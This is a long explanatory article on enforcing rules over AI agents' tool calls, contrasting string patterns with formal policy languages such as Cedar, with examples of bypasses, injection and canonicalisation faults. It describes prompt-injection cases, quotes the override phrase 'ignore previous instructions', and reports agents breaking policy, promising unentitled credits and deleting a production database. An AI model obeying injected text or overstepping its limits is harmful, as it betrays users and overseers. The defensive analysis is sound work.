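# Formal policy languages and string matching as ways to restrict AI agent actions

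## Agent actions and the rules placed on them

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text, connected to software that can take actions such as sending an email, changing a booking or paying out money. Formal policy languages and string matching are two ways to write rules for which of these actions are allowed. A string-matching rule compares characters, for example to find a forbidden word in the text of an action. A formal policy language expresses conditions on the action's data, such as a requirement that an amount of money is below a limit. Both kinds of rule run in ordinary software outside the model.

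### How text becomes an action

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own" but produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with stated arguments. The surrounding software reads the request, runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which replies to the user or makes another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop and lists refunding lost orders as one job a developer might build a tool for.

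Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel arrived broken, and the shop's customer-service agent settles on a refund of 120 dollars. Its tool call might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "12345",
    "amount": 120
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common format for labelled data. The developer has already written a schema, which declares which tools exist, which arguments each one takes and what type each argument has. In a tutorial for a similar tool, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, declares the refund amount as an integer, in dollars, so software can reject a call that gives the amount as text instead of a number, even if no one has written a policy. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to tools, attaches a schema to every tool and requires the servers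 that host tools to validate all inputs and control access.

Anthropic also publishes a less structured tool for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. With this tool, a single piece of text can contain the whole action.

The enforcement point is the software outside the model that allows or blocks a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. The idea is much older than AI agents. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes the traditional arrangement, in which one component intercepts the request and another consults the stored policies and returns the decision, so that administrators can change a policy without rewriting the application.

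A conversation can continue after a call is blocked. The enforcement software in *Sapien* (2026) returns the denial to the agent, which can then correct itself. In a simulated shop in *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who had paid with a gift card wanted 989.70 dollars refunded to a Mastercard. The check compared the proposed refund with the order's payment record and returned the proposal to the agent for revision. The agent then refunded the gift card instead.

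### Why the check sits outside the model

Models can break rules even when the rules are in their prompt. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent through the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with the airline's policy in the agent's prompt. Of the 353 tool calls that changed something, such as a booking, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. Under a more permissive reading of the clause about asking the customer for confirmation, the rate falls to 36.8%. In the retail section the rate was 30.8%. The agent ran on a fairly small open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, so these rates are a poor guide to what the strongest commercial models do. The more general finding is that the benchmark's tools ran the calls that broke the policy, since nothing in a tool call's format distinguishes a permitted refund from a forbidden one.

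An attacker can also cause the mistake through prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input, such as a web page or an email, that gives the agent instructions its user did not give. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it by keeping instructions and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it handles everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and recommends deterministic safeguards on what the system can do over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

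AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. On its banking tasks, Yu and colleagues found that attacks on their undefended agent succeeded in 35 to 47% of cases, depending on the type of attack. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) plants a comment in a support ticket saying that, according to the customer, a staff member has already promised a full refund. The comment gives no order, but an agent that takes the claim at face value could still pay the refund.

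AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that the model cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits, because its plan is the untrusted part. AWS sells a product built on this argument, but a research paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), takes the same approach. It treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything and places the enforcement layer entirely outside it.

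An enforcement point of this kind governs only tool calls. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that offered a customer a cancellation the airline's policy did not allow and a $100 travel certificate the customer was not entitled to. The conversation ended before the database was changed, and the agent received full marks on the benchmark. A check on tool calls would have had nothing to block, because the agent had only made promises.

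### Prompts, judges and deterministic checks

The simplest control is an instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model not to issue large refunds. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and says it led to an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to make no changes. Instructions still help, since an agent that knows the rules will plan better, but they guide the model without enforcing the rules.

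A model judge is a language model asked to decide whether an action complies with a rule written in ordinary language. It can handle rules that nobody knows how to write down exactly, such as a ban on hateful speech, but it also has the weaknesses of a language model. Baracaldo reports that an attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless material in an agent's long-term memory, defeated three published guard systems that rely on models. Judges can also slow an agent down. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one system that consults a model before every state-changing call and found that it lengthened the simulations by 74% on average. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes encouraging results from an open-source model that received structured facts and explicit guidance instead of raw code, although each decision still used tokens.

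A deterministic check is ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input. Such a check can still be wrong, and *ToolGuardian* warns against confusing repeatability with correctness. Oracle describes a design that runs a deterministic check between an agent's planning and execution, and says the result can only be as good as the policies and facts supplied to the check. Oracle also expects companies to use deterministic checks alongside model-based guardrails, because the two address different risks.

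String rules, formal policies and plain program code are all deterministic checks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python functions that inspect a call's arguments and the state of the database. AWS acknowledges that hard-coded checks are more robust than prompts, but says they become difficult to audit when they are scattered across many tools.

### String rules

A string rule works by comparing characters. It can require exact text or match a substring, a run of characters anywhere inside a longer text. It can also use a wildcard, usually an asterisk, that stands for any run of characters, or a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns. For example, the regular expression `[0-9]{5}` means five digits in a row.

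| Kind of string rule | Rule | Text that matches | Text that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` | `issue_refunds` |
| Substring | `holiday` | `summer holiday rota` | `summer leave rota` |
| Wildcard | `report_*.pdf` | `report_march.pdf` | `summary_march.pdf` |
| Regular expression, applied to the whole text | `[0-9]{5}` | `12345` | `1234` |

Such rules are commonly used with language models. Baracaldo cites lists of forbidden words and a regular expression that matches US Social Security numbers as examples of clear policies that software can enforce deterministically.

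### Formal policy languages

A formal policy language is a language for rules with a defined grammar and a precise meaning, evaluated over structured data. Take the rule "refunds must be under 500 dollars". In a simplified notation it might read:

```
permit issue_refund when amount < 500
```

A formal policy language has a grammar that determines which expressions are valid policies. For example, `amount < 500` is valid and `amount < < 500` is not, so the software can reject the second before it takes effect. The language also defines whether each valid policy allows or blocks any given request, so engineers have no room to disagree about what a policy does.

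Typed data is the third part. The policy treats `amount` as a number and can check whether it is smaller than another number. It can also refer to identities. When a tool call arrives, AWS's software builds an authorization request that contains the user's identity, the tool's name, the system that received the call and the arguments. The identity comes from the user's login token. The model supplies the refund amount but not the token, so it cannot make up the identity used in a rule about who may issue refunds. Some languages also cover past events because, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* argues, a single tool call does not always contain enough information to judge it.

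Like a formal policy language, a regular expression has a grammar and a precise meaning, but it is defined over characters and cannot take into account what they stand for. Formal policies can also contain string comparisons. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the documentation for a policy language that AWS developed, shows a refund rule that applies only to a user whose name is exactly "John". The important difference between rules is whether they can use only characters or also numbers, sets, identities and events.

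### Defaults and errors

An allowlist permits only the actions it names, while a denylist blocks only the actions it names. The shop might allowlist `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`, or it might denylist `delete_customer`. If a developer adds a new tool and forgets to update the list, an allowlist blocks the tool and a denylist lets it through. Allowlists follow the principle of default deny, which blocks an action unless some rule permits it. AWS applies this principle to all tool calls that pass through its checkpoint. David C is wary of denylists because a filter that looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" in incoming text will miss the countless other ways of wording the same attack.

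Allowlists and denylists can both be written as string rules or as formal policies. For example, an allowlist of exact tool names uses string matching and denies everything else by default, while a formal policy can be used in a system that permits whatever the policy does not forbid. Comparing a formal allowlist with a denylist of text patterns therefore changes both the type of rule and the default, so the default may account for part of any difference in the results.

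A rule can permit an action its author meant to stop (a false allow) or stop one its author meant to permit (a false block). Yu and colleagues found both errors when they used a language model to turn written policies into deterministic rules. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login, so no conversation could start. In another case, the rule was weaker than the clause it came from and let an attacker's entry reach a calendar.

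A policy written in formal notation can still misstate the requirement it is meant to enforce. AWS's refund example gives the requirement as 500 dollars or less but writes the condition as `amount < 500`, so the policy would block a permitted refund of exactly 500 dollars.

A refund desk might require refunds to be under 500 dollars. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent with authority to refund up to 500 dollars escalated a request for 899 dollars to a billing administrator. A programmer could try to enforce such a limit with a pattern over the text of the tool call, or with a numerical comparison in a policy language. The pattern needs no schema or policy engine, and most programmers already know how to write one. What does a formal policy add, and is it worth the work of writing, checking and maintaining it?

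## Why matching text differs from judging an action

A string rule compares characters rather than amounts of money, so it can enforce the 500-dollar refund limit only if its author works out every way a permitted amount could be written.

### The refund limit as a pattern and as a comparison

Suppose a programmer wants to permit refunds under 500 dollars and writes this regular expression for the text of the amount:

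```
^([0-9]{1,2}|[1-4][0-9]{2})$
```

The caret and the dollar sign mark the start and the end of the text, so the pattern has to match the whole text. The vertical bar means "or". The first alternative covers numbers of one or two digits, and the second covers three-digit numbers that begin with 1, 2, 3 or 4. The pattern therefore handles whole dollars correctly, but if the agent writes 499.00, the decimal point fits neither alternative and the rule blocks a refund that the desk allows.

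Another programmer might prefer a denylist and write a pattern for the amounts to stop:

```
^[5-9][0-9]{2}$
```

This catches 500 to 999. An amount of 1200 has four digits, so the pattern does not match and the refund goes through.

| Amount in the tool call | Allow pattern | Deny pattern | `amount < 500` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `120` | permits | permits | permits |
| `499.00` | blocks (false block) | permits | permits |
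| `750` | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| `1200` | blocks | permits (false allow) | blocks |
| `5e2` (a valid way to write 500 in JSON) | blocks | permits (false allow) | blocks |

The typed comparison gets all five right because the software first converts the text to a number. After that, 499 and 499.00 are the same value, and the number of digits no longer matters.

A careful programmer could repair both patterns. A regular expression can match all the whole numbers below any fixed limit, but the author has to rewrite it whenever the limit changes. For a limit of 475, the allow pattern becomes `^([0-9]{1,2}|[1-3][0-9]{2}|4[0-6][0-9]|47[0-4])$`, while the comparison needs only one new number. If the limit is whatever the customer originally paid, the rule has to compare two varying numbers, and no regular expression can do that for numbers of unlimited length.

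The comparison has gaps too. It permits a refund of -50 dollars, which the allow pattern happens to block. It permits a refund of 499 in any currency, including Kuwaiti dinars, which are worth more than three US dollars each. It also permits three successive refunds of 400 dollars on the same order. To close these gaps, the author needs a lower bound, a currency field and a record of earlier refunds. A typed language lets the author state such conditions, but someone still has to think of them and supply the data.

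A formal policy language can be too limited to express real policies, which often need more than a single comparison. The control layer for agents described in *Brain API* (2026) began with a rule grammar that could compare one field with one value. That grammar could express only 3 of the 49 existing governance policies in the project's test collection. Most of the others required checking a collection of items, as in a rule that every software package in a deployment must come from an approved source. A refund desk would need the same kind of check for "every item on the refund must belong to this order". The designers added rules that apply to all or any of the items in a collection, but the grammar still could not express 21 policies because they needed totals, other arithmetic or pattern matching with general regular expressions.

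### One action written in many ways

An amount of money can be written in a few ways, but a web address can be written in far more. *Security requirement*, a page in the documentation for AWS's policy language Cedar, gives the example of an address with its host name in capitals and four slashes instead of one. This address leads to the same page as the standard version, but a policy that checks for the standard host and path will not match it.

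The same page describes a more dangerous case. Suppose a service identifies each object by a code of letters and digits, and accepts the code in capitals or lower case, with or without dashes. A policy forbids access to one object and gives its code in lower case with dashes. A caller who types the code in capitals gets past the policy because the two texts differ, and the service returns the forbidden object. Cedar is a formal language with typed data, but it does not prevent this bypass, because the identifier reaches the policy as text. If the policy permitted access instead of forbidding it, the mismatch would only block a legitimate request.

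The remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing a value. For the object codes, it might be lower case with dashes. The application converts every incoming code to that form, and policy authors use it in their rules. Cedar omits operators for reformatting text because they would interfere with automated proofs about policies. It also omits them so that policy authors, who may be customers or others outside the team that runs the service, don't each have to discover the formatting rules. The documentation also recommends splitting a web address into separate fields, such as host and path, before the policy runs.

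The enforcement point has to convert the input before checking it. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the opposite order as a weakness, *CWE-180*. Suppose a tool reads files from one folder and a rule blocks any file name containing `../`, the notation for moving up to the parent folder. An attacker sends `%2e%2e%2f`, the same three characters in the encoding that web addresses use. If the check runs first, it finds no `../` and allows the name. The tool then decodes the name and can read a file outside the folder. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. `%252e` becomes `%2e` after the first round and a full stop after the second, so a check between the two rounds would miss it. For the same reason, the enforcement point should give the tool the converted value that it checked and discard the original text.

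A canonical form has to follow the same rules as the program that will act on the value. For example, case matters in file names on many servers but not in host names. Software that lowercases a whole address could therefore treat two different files as one, and a permission for one would cover the other. A rule can also fail when the same thing has two names. In a test of *Sapien*, Google's policy engine for agents, a generated rule required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the booking database stored "London Luxury", so the rule blocked the task the user had asked for.

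### When the checker and the tool read differently

Canonical forms are one way to make a checker and a tool interpret text in the same way. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) state more generally, in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, that a system is secure only if the parts that pass a message between them interpret it in the same way. Ordinary use may never reveal a difference in interpretation, because only an attacker has a reason to look for messages that cause one.

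One of their examples concerns the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker who owned badguy.com could request a certificate for the name `www.paypal.com\x00.badguy.com`, where `\x00` stands for a single invisible character. The organisation that issued certificates would read the whole name, see that it belonged to badguy.com and sign the certificate. Some web browsers treated the invisible character as the end of the text, so they accepted the certificate as PayPal's. The attack worked because the issuer's software and the browsers followed different conventions for storing text, both of them common.

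Tool calls have a similar weak point. Consider these arguments for a refund:

```json
{
  "order_id": "12345",
  "amount": 120,
  "amount": 1200
}
```

When a JSON object repeats a label, some programs keep the first value and many keep the last. If the enforcement point reads the amount as 120 and the refund service reads it as 1200, the rule `amount < 500` permits a refund of 1,200 dollars. The formal policy fails just as a pattern would, because it received the wrong number. Sassaman and colleagues describe the same problem in web requests, where attackers repeat a parameter to get past filters. A safe design rejects repeated labels, or reads the call once and passes the resulting values to both the policy and the tool.

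A checker with a full grammar can still interpret text differently from the program it protects. Several systems for screening database queries used a general grammar for SQL, the standard query language, instead of the particular database's grammar. One vulnerability that Sassaman and colleagues cite affected PostgreSQL, a widely used database. If a checker treated every character as one byte and the database used an encoding with longer characters, an attacker could write text that passed the check but ended a quotation early in the database. Dejector, a system that Sassaman and colleagues favour, avoids the problem by using PostgreSQL's own grammar, but it works only with one particular version of that grammar.

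Whether engineers can prove that two readers agree depends on how complex the language is. An algorithm can always decide whether two regular expressions, which describe the simplest class of languages, match exactly the same texts. No algorithm can decide this in every case for general context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to give messages the simplest language that is sufficient. For an agent's tools, this favours a few separate arguments with simple types over one argument that holds a command in a complex language.

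They also criticise intrusion detection systems, which watch the traffic going to a vulnerable program and try to predict what the program will do with it. Such a monitor has to interpret the input as the program does, and it may be impossible to verify that it does so correctly. The same criticism applies to an enforcement point that inspects a shell command as text, because it has to work out how the shell will split and expand the command. An enforcement point that receives the same parsed arguments as the tool largely avoids this problem.

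### Why nested syntax needs a parser

A regular expression in the classical sense describes the texts that a finite automaton can recognise. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text once, character by character. It can handle sequences, alternatives and repetition, which is enough to match a date or an order number, but it cannot count without limit.

A finite automaton cannot check whether parentheses are balanced at every depth of nesting. There are eleven possible inputs of zero to ten opening parentheses, so an automaton with ten states must end in the same state for at least two of them. If those two are three parentheses and seven, adding three closing parentheses to each produces two texts that the automaton must either both accept or both reject, because it reads the same characters from the same state, even though only the first text is balanced. An automaton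 with more states would fail in the same way on longer texts.

A parser for nested syntax keeps track of nesting with a stack, a store that grows as needed. It adds an entry for each opening parenthesis and removes one for each closing parenthesis. The text is balanced if there is always an entry to remove and the stack is empty at the end. JSON, SQL, shell commands and programming languages all allow one structure inside another, so a program needs a parser to recover their full structure. A regular expression can handle nesting up to a fixed depth, but it quickly becomes unreadable as that depth increases.

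Some researchers built query checkers on finite automata and accepted the loss of precision because, they argued, real programs did not produce the nested forms that cause it. Sassaman and colleagues found four places in PostgreSQL's grammar where such forms occur, including the rules for comparisons and arithmetic, where user input usually ends up. They did not demonstrate an attack, and they acknowledge that the automaton-based tools did well on standard test suites. They doubt that the tools would do as well against attackers who deliberately exploit differences between the approximation and the real grammar.

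Many programming languages extend regular expressions with features such as back-references, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part. The extended patterns can describe more kinds of text, including nested parentheses in some versions, but the guarantees for classical regular expressions no longer apply.

### Injection as a change of structure

SQL injection, an older relative of prompt injection, shows what a parser can detect and a character filter cannot. In an example from Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), an online shop lets customers look up their stored credit cards by type. The shop's program pastes the customer's name and the number of the card type into a query:

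```sql
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

A malicious user enters `2 OR 1=1` as the card type. The database applies AND before OR, so it looks for rows where either the name is John and the type is 2, or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every card number in the table.

As a defence, the shop's program neutralised quotation marks in the input so that nobody could end a quoted text early. The attack contains no quotation marks, so even a rule that banned them altogether would miss it, and that rule would also reject a customer called O'Brian. A list of forbidden phrases has a different problem, since the text `DROP TABLE employee` deletes a table if it is a command and does nothing if it is inside quotation marks as part of a message. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the structure of the whole query.

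Su and Wassermann therefore define an attack by its effect on the parse tree, a diagram of how the parts of a query fit together. In a legitimate query, each piece of user input fills one complete branch of an approved kind. The input `2` does this by filling the place of a value, but `2 OR 1=1` does not, because the `2` belongs to the comparison with `cardtype` and the rest belongs to a new condition. Their program, SQLCheck, marks the start and end of each piece of input with short strings of random letters, then parses the query with a modified grammar that accepts marked text only in approved places. If the parse fails, SQLCheck blocks the query. They proved that this method permits a query exactly when it is valid SQL and is not an attack under their definition.

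SQLCheck was also tested on five web applications, each in two programming languages. For each language, it stopped all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, and each check took about three milliseconds. An independent research group had compiled the attacks from real reports, which makes the test more realistic, but the attacks were not designed to defeat SQLCheck.

The proof depends on the definition of an attack, and Ray and Ligatti argue in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) that this definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless input. If a user enters `exit()` where the query expects a PIN, SQLCheck would allow it because a function call fills one complete branch of the tree, yet the call may still shut something down. A program might also join a user's file name and extension into one quoted text. Neither piece fills a complete branch, so SQLCheck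 would report an attack where there is none. An engineer can tell SQLCheck to refuse function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that engineers would know which forms to refuse.

Their own definition counts any input that ends up outside a finished value as injected code. A finished value, such as a number or quoted text, needs no further computation. For a simplified version of SQL, they prove that every program that always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query is open to attack.

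Their definition helps explain why typed arguments are useful in a tool call. JSON has no notation for calculations, so an `amount` that the schema declares as a number can hold only a finished value. A text argument gives less protection. If the tool behind `look_up_order` pastes the order number into an SQL query, an attacker can inject code through it, and a policy that only checks whether the agent may look up orders will permit the call.

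### Where simple patterns are enough

String rules are still useful, and software can prove facts about classical regular expressions. For example, an algorithm can check whether one pattern permits anything that another does not. It builds an automaton that accepts the texts matching the first pattern but not the second, then searches for a path to an accepting state. Any such path spells out a text that only the first pattern matches. The method works because the texts that a regular expression does not match also form a regular language. It can be slow for large patterns, but it always finishes.

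Such an analysis would have caught the mistake in the refund denylist. A programmer could ask for a whole number, written without leading zeros, that matches neither the allow pattern nor the deny pattern. The smallest is 1000, so the denylist doesn't block everything the allowlist leaves out. The programmer would still have to know that the digits stand for dollars and ask the right question.

Exact matching is stronger than pattern matching when the permitted values are fixed identifiers. OAuth, the system that lets a user give one application access to an account held elsewhere, provides an example. After the user agrees, the server sends the browser, with a credential, to an address that the application registered in advance. An attacker who could change the address might receive the credential. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025), from the internet standards body IETF,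 therefore requires the server to compare the requested address with the registered one character by character, except for the port number when the application runs on the user's own device.

This rule needs no canonical form. Any address the server accepts is identical to the registered one, so any program that reads it later will treat it the same way. A different spelling of the same address is falsely blocked, which is easy to correct. This argument holds only for an allowlist, because an exact match in a denylist has the same weakness as the forbidden object code, where one unexpected spelling was enough to get through.

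An allowlist of tool names is sound for the same reason, provided that the software uses the same name to choose which tool to run. A pattern can also be suitable for checking format, such as whether an order number has five digits. Sassaman and colleagues give a security example from C, where certain functions treat codes beginning with a percent sign as instructions. A regular expression can describe those codes exactly, so a check that admits only text without them is easy to write. They advise using the least powerful language that will do the job, which supports using a simple pattern in cases like this.

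*VIGIL* (2026) also relies partly on plain text matching. It checks the recorded behaviour of agents against formal policies about the order of events and the values that connect them. Text patterns select the events a policy concerns, and a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold together, receives only the results of those matches. If a pattern selects the wrong events, the solver's reasoning will be correct but will apply to the wrong events.

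### Tools that accept a whole program

The most serious objection to formal policies concerns tools whose argument can contain almost anything. *Sapien* contrasts `send_money(recipient, amount)` with `run_python(source)`. The arguments of `send_money` show what the call will do, but `run_python` takes a whole Python program as one string. If a policy language only declares `source` to be a string, it can check little more than a regular expression can. The program might contain `issue_refund("12345", 250 * 2)`, which pays out 500 dollars even though the number 500 doesn't appear in the text.

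A more advanced checker could evaluate that multiplication, but no checker can determine what every program computes. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever refund 500 dollars or more. Suppose one could. For any program without access to the refund tool, one could write a second program that runs the first to its end and then refunds 10,000 dollars. The second program makes that refund exactly when the first one finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

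The same result also rules out software that converts every program to a canonical form, in which programs with the same behaviour always have the same text. Such software could decide whether any two programs behave alike by comparing their canonical forms, and no algorithm can do that in general.

There are several ways to work around the theorem. A checker can refuse every program that it cannot prove safe, although it will then block some safe programs. A designer can replace the general tool with narrower ones, as some products do for shell commands. *Sapien*'s evaluation on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks, denied all agents the general Python tool. Policies for the terminal tool had to name what was permitted, such as a particular text-search program. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well argument rules would control an agent that can run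 arbitrary code.

The enforcement point can also delay its check until the program requests an action. Rice's theorem is about predicting what a program will do, and checking a refund requires no prediction if the program can pay out money only through an ordinary `issue_refund` call. The enforcement point checks the final amount when the call arrives, so it doesn't matter how the program calculated it. This works only if the program has no other route to the money, such as a password for the payment system or a direct connection to the database.

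Free text raises a different problem. A policy can fix the recipient of an email, but it cannot check whether the email summarizes a document honestly, because an honest summary has no exact definition. *Sapien* assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool every model judge. Among the attacks that still got past its policies, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning that a deterministic check could not decide, usually in text that the agent wrote. The AgentDojo figure includes many cases where the attacker only wanted the agent to output a certain sentence, which involves no tool call. The rest include altered files and messages, where the policy had permitted the right tool but could not judge what the agent wrote with it.

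## Reported failures of string rules

In June 2023, the designers of Cedar, AWS's policy language, reported that an application built on it had used a faulty string rule in production. *Disallow embedded whitespace in string representations of the EntityUID* (2023), a proposal to change Cedar, explains the mistake and the repair.

### A type name with a space in it

Every object in a Cedar request has a type, whose name can show which application the object belongs to, as in `ExampleCo::Photoflash::User`. Actions, such as viewing a photo, have type names that end in `Action`. The application let callers send descriptions of objects with a request, but callers weren't supposed to describe actions, so it checked each type name against the regular expression `.*::Action`, which matches any text followed by `::Action`.

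Cedar ignored spaces, line breaks and comments around the double colon, so it treated a name containing `:: Action` the same as one containing `::Action`. The pattern matched only the second. The application's developers had assumed that Cedar would reject the version with a space, but Cedar accepted it, so callers could avoid a check that the application meant to apply to them. The proposal describes this as a bug and mentions no attack.

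These developers had worked with Cedar for more than a year. Many members of Cedar's own team hadn't known about the spaces either, and the behaviour was noticed only because of a typing error in a demonstration. According to the proposal, a formal policy could fail in the same way. A policy that forbids changes when the namespace equals `"ExampleCo::Photoflash"` compares text, so a caller could get around it by writing the same namespace with extra spaces.

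Cedar's designers released a fix ten days after they began the proposal. The function that turns text into a type name now rejects spaces, comments and control characters. It accepts only a name's canonical form, so the application's pattern and Cedar use the same text. Applications could already have converted names to this form with Cedar's tools, but the designers expected few developers to know that they needed to.

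The designers also considered banning the extra spaces inside policies. This would have made it harder to write misleading policies, because odd spacing and comments can hide a policy's real effect from a human reader. They rejected the idea because a customer might already have a policy that forbids an action and contains an accidental space. Under the stricter grammar, that policy would produce an error, and Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error when it makes a decision. If a broader policy permitted the action, the request would then go through, and default deny would not stop it. Cedar's policy grammar still ignores spaces and comments.

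### Classes of error in the weakness catalogue

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has separate entries for several mistakes with string rules. One entry, *CWE-184*, covers incomplete denylists. In its main example, a program removes the word `script` from user input to keep scripts out of a web page. The program looks only for lower-case letters, but browsers also accept capitals.

The other filters in the entry also missed dangerous inputs. One web application filtered addresses that began with `http` or `https`, but not `ftp`. Another product stopped users from automatically opening `.exe` files, which are Windows programs, but accepted `.lnk` files, shortcuts that can lead to a program. More recently, the denylist in an interface for generating text with language models omitted the backslash, which separates folders on Windows, so attackers could delete arbitrary files on Windows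 machines.

MITRE says developers often write denylists of dangerous inputs as a quick fix and include only the best-known ones. It recommends using denylists to detect suspicious activity and lists of permitted inputs for protection. Tests can give false confidence, because an incomplete denylist may block common attacks but miss small variations on them.

Incorrect regular expressions have their own entry, MITRE's *CWE-185*. One example is a program that looks up phone numbers and checks its input with this pattern:

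```
\d+-\d+
```

Here `\d+` means one or more digits. The programmer wanted to accept only digits and a hyphen, but the pattern matches them anywhere in the text. An input that contains both a phone number and a shell command passes the check, and the program sends all of it to the shell. The refund patterns in the previous section avoided this mistake by using a caret and a dollar sign to cover the whole text. This fix still needs care in several programming languages, where the dollar sign also matches just before a final line break.

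CIRCL's *CWE-185*, a list of reported flaws of this class, includes a 2024 case in authentik, an open-source program that manages logins. Before sending a user to an address after login, authentik compared it with a permitted address, which it treated as a regular expression. If an administrator had not set a permitted address, authentik saved the first one it received without escaping the characters that have a special meaning in regular expressions. A full stop in a regular expression matches any character, so the saved address also matched addresses that differed from it only at the full stops. The exact comparison that the IETF requires for OAuth would have prevented this.

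MITRE suspects that mistakes in regular expressions contribute to many flaws that take several steps to exploit, but says that people rarely diagnose these flaws in enough detail to identify such mistakes. The number of catalogued cases is therefore a poor measure of how common the mistakes are.

The encoded file names in the previous section belong to a third class, validation before canonicalisation. The mistake can also defeat an allowlist. In another example from MITRE, a Java program accepts a file path only if it begins with `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../` does begin that way, but it leads to the top of the file system. The corrected program works out the real location first:

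```java
File f = new File(path);
if (f.getCanonicalPath().startsWith("/safe_dir/"))
{
    return f.getCanonicalPath();
}
```

Both versions use the same string comparison, but the second applies it to the path that the computer will actually use.

### What command rules compare in coding agents

Coding agents write and test software on a programmer's computer, and they do much of this work by running shell commands. Approving every command would be tiresome, so these products let users write rules that approve or block commands in advance. Many of these rules match the text of the command.

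Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks shell commands against rules by comparing characters. The rule `Bash(git log *)` matches any command in Bash, a common shell, that begins with `git log`, where git is a program that records changes to code. Spaces affect what a rule matches, so `Bash(ls *)` matches commands that list files, while `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program. Users can mark each rule as deny, ask or allow. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule.

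Claude Code does some parsing before it compares a command with its rules. It splits the command at operators such as `&&`, which joins two commands, so a rule that allows one command doesn't cover another attached to it. It also removes certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit. A deny rule applies if any part of the command matches, including nested parts. When Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user instead of treating the command as read-only.

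Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares whole words. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for a feature that OpenAI still calls experimental, gives an example for `gh`, a program that works with the code-hosting site GitHub. Shortened, it reads:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
    not_match = ["gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888"],
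)
```

Codex turns a command into a list of words and checks whether the list begins with the words in the pattern. A rule for `ls` can't match `lsof` by accident, because the two are different words. The last two lines are tests that Codex checks when it loads the rule, so the author learns of a mistake before the rule takes effect. The `not_match` line also shows that the rule depends on the order in which the agent writes the words. The command would view the same item, but the rule doesn't apply because an option comes before `view`.

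Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script is a simple chain of plain words. If the script uses more advanced features, Codex doesn't interpret it and compares the whole script with the rules as a single command. This is cautious for allow rules, because permission for one harmless command can't extend to a complicated script that contains it.

### The vendors' own warnings

Anthropic calls shell patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule intended to limit `curl`, a program that downloads web pages, to addresses on GitHub. The rule stops matching if an option comes before the address or the address begins with `https` instead of `http`. Anthropic says that deny rules cover the form of a command that the model usually writes and that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Lecture slides from UT Austin likewise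 describe deny patterns on commands as "guardrails against accidents".

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar role for the rules in the company's internal use of Codex. Engineers get through ordinary work faster because common harmless commands run without approval. The company blocks particular dangerous commands or sends them to a person for review.

Both products also have a sandbox, which sets stronger limits by restricting what a running program can reach. According to a University of Vermont guide, the operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox on shell commands and every program they start. The network limits described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also apply to programs that a command starts. A sandbox therefore works without interpreting the command's text, but it cannot distinguish a permitted refund from a forbidden one if both go to the same payment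 service.

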